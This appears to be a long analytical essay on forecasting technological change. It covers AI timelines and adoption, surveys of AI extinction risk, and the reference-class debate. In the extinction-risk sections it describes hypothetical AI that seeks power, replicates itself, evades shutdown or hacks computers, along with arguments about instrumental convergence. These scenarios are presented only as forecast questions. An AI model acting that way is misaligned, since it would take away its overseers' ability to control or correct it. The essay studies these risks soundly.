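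At 65% of the scenario's pace, the programming milestone it placed 23 months after publication would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. The scenario was too fast, but it was still closer to events than a forecast of no change, which would have scored zero on the same scale. The grade covers only 2025, so it does not test the scenario's main claim. Most of the acceleration in the scenario comes in 2026 and 2027, after AI has taken over much of the research. Epoch's index provides a little evidence from after 2025. Up to September 2026, it had grown at about the same rate since 2024, with no sign of a further speed-up.

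### What forecasters expected in 2026

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer some of the same questions. In a question published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

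ForecastBench uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131 and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101. The superforecasters who had been too sceptical about mathematics were the quickest to expect AI to overtake them.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that several of the superforecasters considered the test too easy to beat, so they did not necessarily mean that AI would forecast better than they do. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems answer different questions, many of them about weather, sport or share prices, where access to data helps more than judgement. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one may pass by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of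 passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

These objections are sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a reason to play down the competition. Its strongest evidence was that in February 2026 the best AI system's error score on questions taken from prediction markets was still almost 50% higher than the superforecasters'.

The panel expected much slower change over longer horizons. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In another 2026 report, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially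 underestimating progress. Those results are a good reason to revise the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores, but a weaker reason to revise its AGI dates, because a system can pass tests in many fields long before it can do every job in them.

### Capability, adoption and *AI as Normal Technology*

Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than its test scores have risen. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

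Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. A forecast of software output extrapolated from coding activity would therefore have been far too high.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that such gaps are to be expected. They divide the spread of a technology into four stages, each with its own delays: researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. A hospital, for example, has to find out whether a tool works on its own patients before relying on it, and cannot learn this from test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor note that lawyers' daily work differs from answering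 bar exam questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that it will probably transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

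This is a forecast of regime persistence because it assumes that AI will spread by the same process as earlier technologies. *AI 2027* assumes that a different process, feedback from AI to AI research, will take over.

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics reply that people are adopting AI unusually fast. Alexander and colleagues argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that workers can start using a chatbot without waiting for their employer to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this, citing an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

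The 2026 figures partly support both sides. If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will pass half in a little under five years. Electric motors went from about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories to over half between 1899 and 1919. This comparison makes AI's spread look too fast, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for one small task.

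Revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of $30.5 billion in December 2025. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of more than $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters. Customers are unlikely to pay this much for something they barely use, but many may be paying for experiments that have not yet raised their own output.

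Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several people who had written *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system, if companies deployed it soon, would not be normal. They disagreed about how likely that was in the next few years. Slow adoption by ordinary firms is weak evidence on this point, because in *AI 2027* the most important automation happens inside one AI company, which can use its own systems without waiting for anyone else.

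## Extinction risk from AI: a forecast with no agreed reference class

Human extinction has no earlier cases to count, and if a prediction of it came true, nobody would be left to score it. People who have studied the risk from AI still estimate its probability, and their estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred.

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians gives only a rough guide, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and experts about one in four. The groups therefore disagreed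 mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

Forecasters' records so far don't show whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-run risk. Accuracy on those questions would be weak evidence about extinction anyway, since they covered only about three years and many were not about AI.

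### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put it above 10%. This concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, all recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

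For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where participants had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median answer rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

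Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, and a fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other's case much as that group had. The researchers chose participants for their disagreement, so the gap doesn't measure how far apart forecasters are in general.

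### A disagreement about speed

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The study defined it as AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, compared with 88% for the concerned group.

The groups also came closer together when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The researchers asked when AI might first cause extinction, halve the population, or push average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. These were the median answers:

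| First bad outcome | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%. The wide definition also partly explains the agreement over a thousand years. On the narrower question of whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.02% and 12%.

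Still, the table shows that the sceptics' forecast for this century is low in large part because they expected delay. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and, as with driverless cars, a long tail of tasks that AI could not do. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

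The sceptics' forecast assumed regime persistence, in that they accepted that AI would improve enormously but expected it to spread as slowly as earlier technologies had. The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development. If the sceptics are wrong about the pace, some of the risk they assigned to later centuries should move into this one.

Faster growth would not necessarily settle the argument. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But when participants were asked what such growth would imply about existential risk, ten said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said the same. Some thought the growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

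### Whose claim is extraordinary

The sceptics considered extinction by 2100 an extraordinary claim, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was extraordinary to expect people to go on surviving alongside something more intelligent than they are.

The concerned group said base rates were a poor guide to a technology that would change the world so radically. But they had their own reference class, the species that died out after humans arrived, including many large mammals in Australia and the Americas. These cases can be counted, and the participant who looked into them ended up less worried. They are still a weak guide to AI, because people are designing AI, whereas the extinct mammals had no influence over what humans were like. The cases are also not independent, since the same species was involved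 in all of them, and many smaller animals survived.

The sceptics' class of slow changes is vaguer. They also mentioned earlier fears about technology, such as the Y2K bug, which did little damage. But programmers had spent years fixing it, so the case is better evidence that people respond to warnings than that the warnings were false. The sceptics did expect people to respond to dangerous AI, and this part of their argument doesn't depend on the world changing slowly.

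### Multiplying the steps

Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other group was about how many things would have to go wrong before everyone died. Suppose powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 15% chance of seeking human extinction if it does, which was one sceptic's estimate. Suppose also, using invented figures, that people have a 10% chance of failing to stop it and that it then has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2100. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.135%, close to the sceptics' median.

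Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this method in their 2023 paper to forecast when transformative AGI would arrive, not what it would do. They listed ten conditions for its arrival by 2043, including cheap robots and no disruption by war, and gave them probabilities from 16% to 95%, which multiply to 0.4%. Such products are very sensitive to the inputs. Ten conditions at 58% each would also give about 0.4%, but ten at 80% would give 11%.

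Forecasters also have to estimate each probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, which people find hard. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. An even chance at each stage gave him about a 2% chance overall, and he won the nomination. His win doesn't refute the method, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be well above even. Similarly, an AI that had defeated every attempt to stop it would be formidable. If its chance of then killing everyone were 50% instead of 10%, the product in the first example would rise to about 0.7%.

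Adding steps tends to lower the answer too, because people rarely give any step a probability of 100%. Ten steps at 95% each have a combined probability of about 60%. Tetlock's experts made the opposite mistake about Canada, giving probabilities that were too high, when he split the possible outcomes into separate scenarios rather than splitting one outcome into successive steps.

The concerned group replied that survival also needs many steps. Someone has to find a way to control powerful AI, every leading developer has to use it, and nobody can be allowed to misuse the result. If each step has a 70% chance, humanity's chance of survival is only 34%. This calculation and the sceptics' can't both be right, because the chances of extinction and survival must add up to 100%.

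Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the outcome only if every step is necessary. People could survive without a way to control AI if it never became able or inclined to kill them. AI could also cause extinction without seeking it, by using up the resources people live on.

Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a significant part of the groups' disagreement came from their different views on AI's goals. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would help with very few of the goals an AI might have, and that systems trained on human data would probably learn human values. Concerned participants argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being switched off, an idea called instrumental convergence. The sceptics accepted that this was possible but wanted to see it happen in real systems before giving it much weight.

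Extinction requires everyone to die, so that step in the chain is necessary by definition. Both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone among the best arguments for a lower risk. The long-chain argument is therefore stronger against extinction than against lesser disasters. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, about ten times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median for the same event was 32%.

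### What humanity's survival can show

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated what humanity's long survival implies in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). If the chance of extinction is p in every year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

If the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving its roughly 200,000 years so far would have been less than one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, so the risk is probably lower still. Even at that rate, the chance of natural extinction before 2100 would be only about 0.09%.

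Our ancestors faced asteroids, volcanoes and diseases throughout those 200,000 years, but they did not face AI. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall point out that their limits on extinction risk don't apply to new dangers. For these, we can count only the years since the danger appeared. People have survived for 81 years with nuclear weapons, which by the same 10% standard rules out only an annual extinction risk above about 2.8%. A 2.8% annual risk would give humanity an 88% chance of dying out by 2100, so this limit is not very reassuring. We have little or no such record for AI powerful enough to threaten everyone.

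Some philosophers think that even the long record is misleading. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people can't find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, so they will underestimate how often such catastrophes occur. If half of 1,000 inhabited planets suffered a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten, 550 planets would still be inhabited, and only 50 of those would have had the disaster. Historians on the inhabited planets would find that it had struck 9% of them, although it had struck 50% of the original 1,000.

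Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates of risk in the way supporters of the anthropic shadow claim. An example shows how survival can be evidence even though nobody can observe their own death. A soldier has to cross a field and thinks it equally likely to contain many mines or few. He has a 10% chance of crossing alive if there are many and 90% if there are few. If he reaches the other side, he should think the odds are 9 to 1 that there are few.

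A defender of the shadow could reply that the soldier was alive before he started, whereas nobody was watching before our species existed. That may matter for estimates based on the distant past, but not for nuclear weapons, since people were alive when the danger began. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall tested whether this kind of bias affected their limits and thought it unlikely. But removing the shadow would make the survival record a better guide only to old dangers, because years without powerful AI still wouldn't be evidence about years with it.

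### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, deriving it from a well-tested theory, or using judgement. They argue that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class and no such theory, which leaves only judgement. An excellent record of forecasting elections does not show that a forecaster can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk when the event has no precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of views.

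The 2023 study supports their doubts about reliability. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI had already caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned group's median answer was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. One participant answered 90% and another answered 6%.

However, a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small. It may not need a precise figure. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. Cheap precautions could be worthwhile at any of these levels. An expensive measure, such as stopping AI development for decades, might be justified at the concerned group's 20%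 but not at the sceptics' 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters most for decisions about expensive measures. It is a good reason not to base those decisions on one group's median, but it does not show that the risk is negligible.

### Events the sceptics named in advance

Participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The table gives each group's median probability for some of these events, and the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happened. Their estimate was otherwise about 0.1%.

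| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of the event | Concerned group's chance of the event | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, then one ten times as large | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI heavily influences a democratic election without anyone telling it to | 0.3% | 2% | 1% |
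| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |

Most of these events would raise the sceptics' estimate about tenfold, but only to about 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%.

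The question about METR was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only slightly. For the median pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Much of this reduction would come from the case in which METR finds nothing, which would lower the concerned group's median from 25% to about 23%.

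The concerned group and the sceptics each said they would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their risk estimates, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change their estimate.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for more informative questions. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and wrote 75 questions based on the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the outcome of each question would change their view of extinction risk. The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. The next was whether AI systems would take away many people's ordinary freedoms by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age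 citizens from taking part in a national election. Even the top question was only about 6% as informative to the superforecasters as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The experts were more interested than the superforecasters in whether anyone had managed to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment).

The events in the table would also test the two groups' short-term forecasts. The concerned group gave a probability six times as high as the sceptics' that developers would try to disable an expensive system after it sought power (for example, by hacking other computers on its own). If that happens by 2030, it will support the concerned group's view of the next few years, but by the sceptics' own estimates, it should raise their forecast of existential catastrophe only to 0.2%.

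## Telling a justified exception from special pleading

People in a financial boom usually have reasons for thinking that past crashes don't apply to them. *This Time Is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009), a title Reinhart has said is ironic, traces such claims through eight centuries of crises in 66 countries. This history is the best support for the charge that calling a situation "unprecedented" is an excuse, because people have made the claim so often and the results are on record.

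### Booms that were supposed to be exempt

In *Causes of Financial Crises Past and Present* (2012), Reinhart and Rogoff describe a sequence that recurs across countries and centuries. An innovation appears, such as the steam engine, the joint-stock company or a new kind of bond. Early investors earn unusually high returns, others rush in, and banks overextend themselves to avoid missing out. Investors conclude that risk is under control and the old rules for valuing assets no longer apply. Then prices stop rising, firms that borrowed heavily take losses, lenders cut back and the economy shrinks.

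Each time, people cited reforms, better policy and new technology as reasons their own boom was sound. In 2006, economists in rich countries could also point to the "Great Moderation", about twenty years in which their economies had fluctuated less than before. Many of them thought a severe financial crisis was unlikely, but one began in 2007.

Some of these reasons were true. Steam engines did transform the economy, and the internet became as important as many investors of the 1990s had hoped. The Nasdaq share index still lost more than three quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. A technology can be a real exception, and investors can still be wrong to think that the price of its shares no longer matters. Anyone who claims an exception therefore has to specify which rule no longer applies.

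The people who claimed an exemption in 2006 were also expecting things to go on as before, based on twenty calm years. Anyone who looked at two centuries would have expected another crisis eventually. Reinhart and Rogoff note that major defaults usually come years or decades apart, which helps create the illusion that they are over.

In a study by Reinhart and Graciela Kaminsky, 18 of 26 banking crises came within five years after a country loosened its financial rules. This doesn't show how often loosening leads to a crisis, because the 26 cases leave out countries like Canada, where it went smoothly. The study did find that crises were more likely after loosening than at other times. That is a good reason to distrust the next boom, but it can't show that every claim to be an exception is false.

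### Why "use the base rate" is incomplete advice

The American economy of 2006 belonged to both the class of credit booms and the class of calm, well-managed economies, and forecasts based on the two classes differed. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty also affects accounts of probability that don't define it as a frequency, including versions of the view that a probability is a degree of belief, although people often regard it as a problem only for frequency accounts. In his view, the accounts that avoid the problem do so by giving too little guidance about what anyone should believe.

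The common advice to use the narrowest class that still has enough cases doesn't always identify a single class, because a forecaster can narrow a class in more than one way. In 1958, fusion belonged to the class of nuclear reactions that had already worked in a bomb. The only other member was fission, which was supplying a Soviet electricity grid nine years after Hiroshima, so Bhabha's twenty-year forecast looked cautious. Fusion also belonged to the class of schemes for getting power from atoms by a method that had never released more energy than it used. That class included earlier schemes using radium and proton beams, all of which had failed. Fusion was the only member of both classes, so the overlap had no past cases to count.

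A forecaster could still have had grounds for choosing between them. A fission reactor can be a pile of solid uranium and graphite, while a fusion reactor has to contain a gas at many millions of degrees. That makes fusion harder to engineer, so the success of fission was a poor guide to it. But seeing this requires some knowledge of how the machines work, and the outside view is supposed to set such details aside.

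### The quarrel over the outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. One example was a team Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a school curriculum in Israel. After about a year, each member wrote down how long the rest would take, and the estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague with experience of other curriculum teams how those had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The colleague knew this, but his estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

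Robin Hanson applied the same lesson to his forecast that economic growth would jump again, as it had with farming and industry. In a 2008 post, he predicted that people would make excuses for treating the next jump as an exception, and he recommended keeping "a wary open mind" about such excuses. Another writer classed the same idea, a coming transformation by AI, with beliefs in the arrival of a new world, which had allegedly never come true.

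Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objected to both in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted the outside view for cases like students' homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had usually finished earlier essays. Yudkowsky compared a new essay to another ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He argued that self-improving AI does not come from the same barrel as farming.

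To make the point, he chose a class of his own, which contained the origin of life and the appearance of human designers alongside evolution. Judged against that class, a forecast of business as usual would look absurdly conservative. He did not want readers to accept that class either. He objected that each side could pick a class to suit its conclusion, a game he called "reference class tennis", and that people then invoked the "outside view" to suggest that further argument was pointless.

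Hanson replied that this was unfair, because he had spent years discussing Yudkowsky's arguments and because warning that a kind of argument tends to be weak does not end the conversation. He suggested comparing how well each side's concepts had worked when other people used them to make forecasts. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to list the underlying events without labels and ask how much they implied about AI. These proposals are compatible. Listing the events shows that Hanson's forecast rests on a handful of transitions, and checking track records shows that Yudkowsky's causal reasoning about self-improving AI had hardly any record.

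Kokotajlo later proposed, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, that people drop the term and name the method they are using. After a correction from Yudkowsky, he added that people often call an analogy a reference class, although a reference class needs more cases and a closer resemblance. By that standard, Hanson's growth modes and Yudkowsky's two great transitions are both analogies. A reviewer objected that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term, and preferred asking people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo found this sensible but stood by his stronger proposal. The reviewer's version is probably enough, since a forecaster who is asked will either give a count of cases or admit to not having one.

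### Claims that survive any outcome

Someone who says a technology is unprecedented can explain away any missed date. Yudkowsky's prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly had a milder form of this weakness. He gave it as an example of the "weak, vague predictions" that causal reasoning produces. Because it sets no date, no year without such an event can count against it.

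The claim that "nothing has changed yet" is just as hard to refute before the change comes. Zucker quotes Scott Alexander's summary of how people reasoned early in the Covid-19 pandemic, that nobody needed to panic because the United States had only ten cases. Alexander compared this to staying calm about an approaching asteroid because it is still several weeks away. If ten cases double every three days, they become about 10,000 after a month and 10 million after two. For most of that time, a person who looks only at the total can say that hardly anyone is ill.

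How much a lack of progress should lower a forecast depends on when signs of progress would be expected. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. If it will arrive by then, there is an 80% chance that a working prototype already exists, and otherwise there would be none. If there is no prototype, the forecast falls from 20% to about 5%. But if prototypes appear only just before such technologies arrive, so that the 80% chance is instead 10%, the lack of one lowers the forecast only to about 18%. A sceptic who cites a lack of progress should therefore say what signs of it they would expect by now.

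Both sides can make their claims testable by giving probabilities and dates for intermediate events. One result will rarely settle the matter, since a breakthrough that a sceptic gives a 5% chance will sometimes happen. But if ten out of twenty such breakthroughs happen, the sceptic can't put it down to bad luck. Similarly, an enthusiast who gave each of ten events an 80% chance of happening by a certain date can't dismiss them all as delays if every date is missed.

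### Five tests for an exception

The arguments and cases so far suggest five questions to ask when someone claims that past experience does not apply. The questions are a synthesis, not an established method, and nobody has tested them on a new set of forecasts.

1. Does the claim name a cause that was absent from the earlier cases?
2. Have any measurements already left the old pattern?
3. Does the claim include a dated prediction that could fail?
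4. Would past false alarms have failed the first two tests?
5. Have the people who expect no change said what would change their minds?

The first question rules out differences that don't affect whether the technology will work. The second requires evidence that the new cause is already having an effect. A date makes a claim easier to check, but not more likely. Two of the AI forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala give as examples had dates and still failed. One, from 1950, was that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2000, and the other, from 2011, was that AI would be replacing scientists within a decade.

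The fourth question is the hardest because it requires searching for failures that most people have forgotten. Investors in 2006 could name a cause (better policy) and an indicator (two decades of calm). Investors before earlier crashes could have named something similar, so neither the cause nor the indicator was much evidence that past patterns no longer applied. Hanson made a similar comparison when he told AI Impacts that, on an outside view, the AI boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones. He thought AI was probably at least a century away.

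The fifth question tests the sceptics. If they refuse to say what would raise their estimates, that doesn't make the exception more likely, but it means their continued doubt carries little information. The sceptics about AI risk in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues did name events that would raise theirs.

The table applies the questions to a specific claim in each case, using what people could have known at the time. In the fourth column of answers, "yes" means earlier false alarms would have failed.

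| Case and claim | New cause | Indicators | Dated prediction | False alarms ruled out | Sceptics' stated signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, mid-1903: a powered flight with a pilot within five years | Yes: steerable gliders and lighter engines | Yes: longer, controlled glides | Weak: Wells's "before 1950" | Mostly: Maxim had power without control | Yes, but the wrong ones: a new metal or force |
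| Nuclear energy, September 1933: a working source within 20 years | No | No: every method used more energy than it released | No | No: people had hoped for it since 1903 | Vague: new means or knowledge |
| Nuclear energy, March 1939: a chain reaction within five years | Yes: fission | Yes: about two neutrons per fission | No | Yes: earlier schemes had no surplus neutrons | Yes: Landau had named such neutrons in 1934 |
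| Fusion, January 1958: electricity by 1975 | Partly: magnetic fields might hold the plasma | Doubtful: neutrons of unknown origin | Yes: Bhabha's 20 years | No: "false neutrons" were already known | Partly: proof of the neutrons' source |
| Driverless cars, 2015: rides for the public by 2020 | Yes: machine learning and better sensors | Partly: road tests with safety drivers | Yes: company dates from 2017 to 2020 | No: a car had steered itself most of the way across America in 1995 | No agreed sign |
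| Solar power, 2010: costs fall steadily for ten more years | Yes: small panels made in huge numbers | Yes: three decades of falling costs | Yes: about 10% a year | Mostly: nuclear power's early fall lasted about a decade | No |
| AI, August 2022: scores on hard tests keep rising fast | Yes: larger models trained on more data | Yes: 6.9% to 50.3% on MATH | Yes: Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 | Partly: earlier booms also had impressive demonstrations | No |

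The answers would have favoured flight in 1903, a chain reaction in 1939, solar power and AI test scores, and all four claims came true. They would have counted against the claim that fusion would arrive by 1975, which proved false. The answers were mixed for driverless cars, and driverless rides began in 2020 but in only one area.

Each answer applies only to the claim in its row. Rising test scores were good evidence in 2022 that scores would keep rising, but much weaker evidence that AI would soon do most people's jobs. Likewise, surplus neutrons in 1939 supported the forecast of a chain reaction more strongly than the forecast of a bomb.

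### Where the tests go wrong

The tests' worst miss is nuclear energy. The claim failed nearly every test in 1933, but Fermi's team had a reactor running nine years later. Reading the public evidence more carefully would not have helped, because nobody yet knew of an element that could sustain a chain reaction. The tests can identify an exception only after somebody has found its cause. A forecaster who gets mostly "no" answers should therefore assign a low probability rather than zero, and check again when new results appear.

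Secrecy creates a similar problem. By 1941, the best evidence about an atomic bomb was in classified reports, and in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew how well GPT-4 performed. In both cases, outsiders would have answered the second question too pessimistically.

A claim can also pass the tests and turn out to be false. In 1965, someone who expected nuclear electricity to keep getting cheaper could have named a cause, that builders were gaining experience, and an indicator, that costs seemed to be falling. Costs then rose. In 2003, a forecast that processors would keep getting faster at the old rate would have done even better on the first three questions. Only someone who asked whether the cause could continue would have noticed the limit on voltage.

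A claim about a technology can pass the tests even if a particular project fails. Langley's powered models had flown by mid-1903, so anyone using the tests to choose an inventor to back might well have chosen him over the Wrights.

Hindsight makes the table look better than it should. We now know that control was the missing part of the aeroplane, so "steerable gliders" looks like a decisive cause. A reader in 1903 could have thought, as Newcomb did, that engines or materials mattered more, and answered the first question differently. Words like "mostly" and "partly" also make it easier to choose answers that fit the known result. In January 1958, a reader who trusted Cockcroft's 90% figure would have answered "yes" on fusion's indicators, not "doubtful" as in the table.

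The cases also helped suggest the questions, so their agreement is weak evidence. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 sets of answers. If seven cases each have a different set, some rule will always fit all seven outcomes, even if the questions have nothing to do with success. A better trial would take a long list of old forecasts, such as Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, and have people who didn't know the outcomes answer the questions from documents of the time. Nearly everyone knows that home computers arrived, so obscure inventions would work better. The best trial would record answers now for claims that nobody can yet check.

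### How much evidence overturns a 2% prior

A claim can pass most of the tests and still be unlikely, because the result also depends on the starting probability. A prior of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. To reach a given probability, the ratio has to be:

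| Probability after the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 |
| 25% | 16 |
| 50% | 49 |
| 90% | 441 |

The fourth test matters so much because false alarms limit the ratio. If true breakthroughs always produce a kind of evidence, and one false alarm in ten produces it too, the ratio is 10, which raises a 2% prior to about 17%. That evidence alone would raise the prior to even odds only if no more than about one false alarm in 49 produced it. Impressive demonstrations rarely meet that standard, because promoters of failed inventions give them too.

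Several moderate pieces of evidence can together be as convincing as one strong piece. If a new cause, a changed trend and a working prototype have likelihood ratios of 5, 5 and 2, their product is 50, which brings the probability to just over one half. But the forecaster can multiply the ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something that the others did not already show. In January 1958, a reader could have counted ZETA's neutrons, Cockcroft's confidence and the newspaper reports as three reasons to expect fusion power. But the confidence and the reports both depended on the neutrons, so all three lost their value as evidence when the Harwell team traced the neutrons to instabilities.

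Even evidence that people consider important often has a modest likelihood ratio. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an unusually informative question with a sceptic who puts existential catastrophe from AI at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some warning event by 2030. If the event happens, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The rise corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Three separate events of that strength would raise the estimate from 1% to about 29%.

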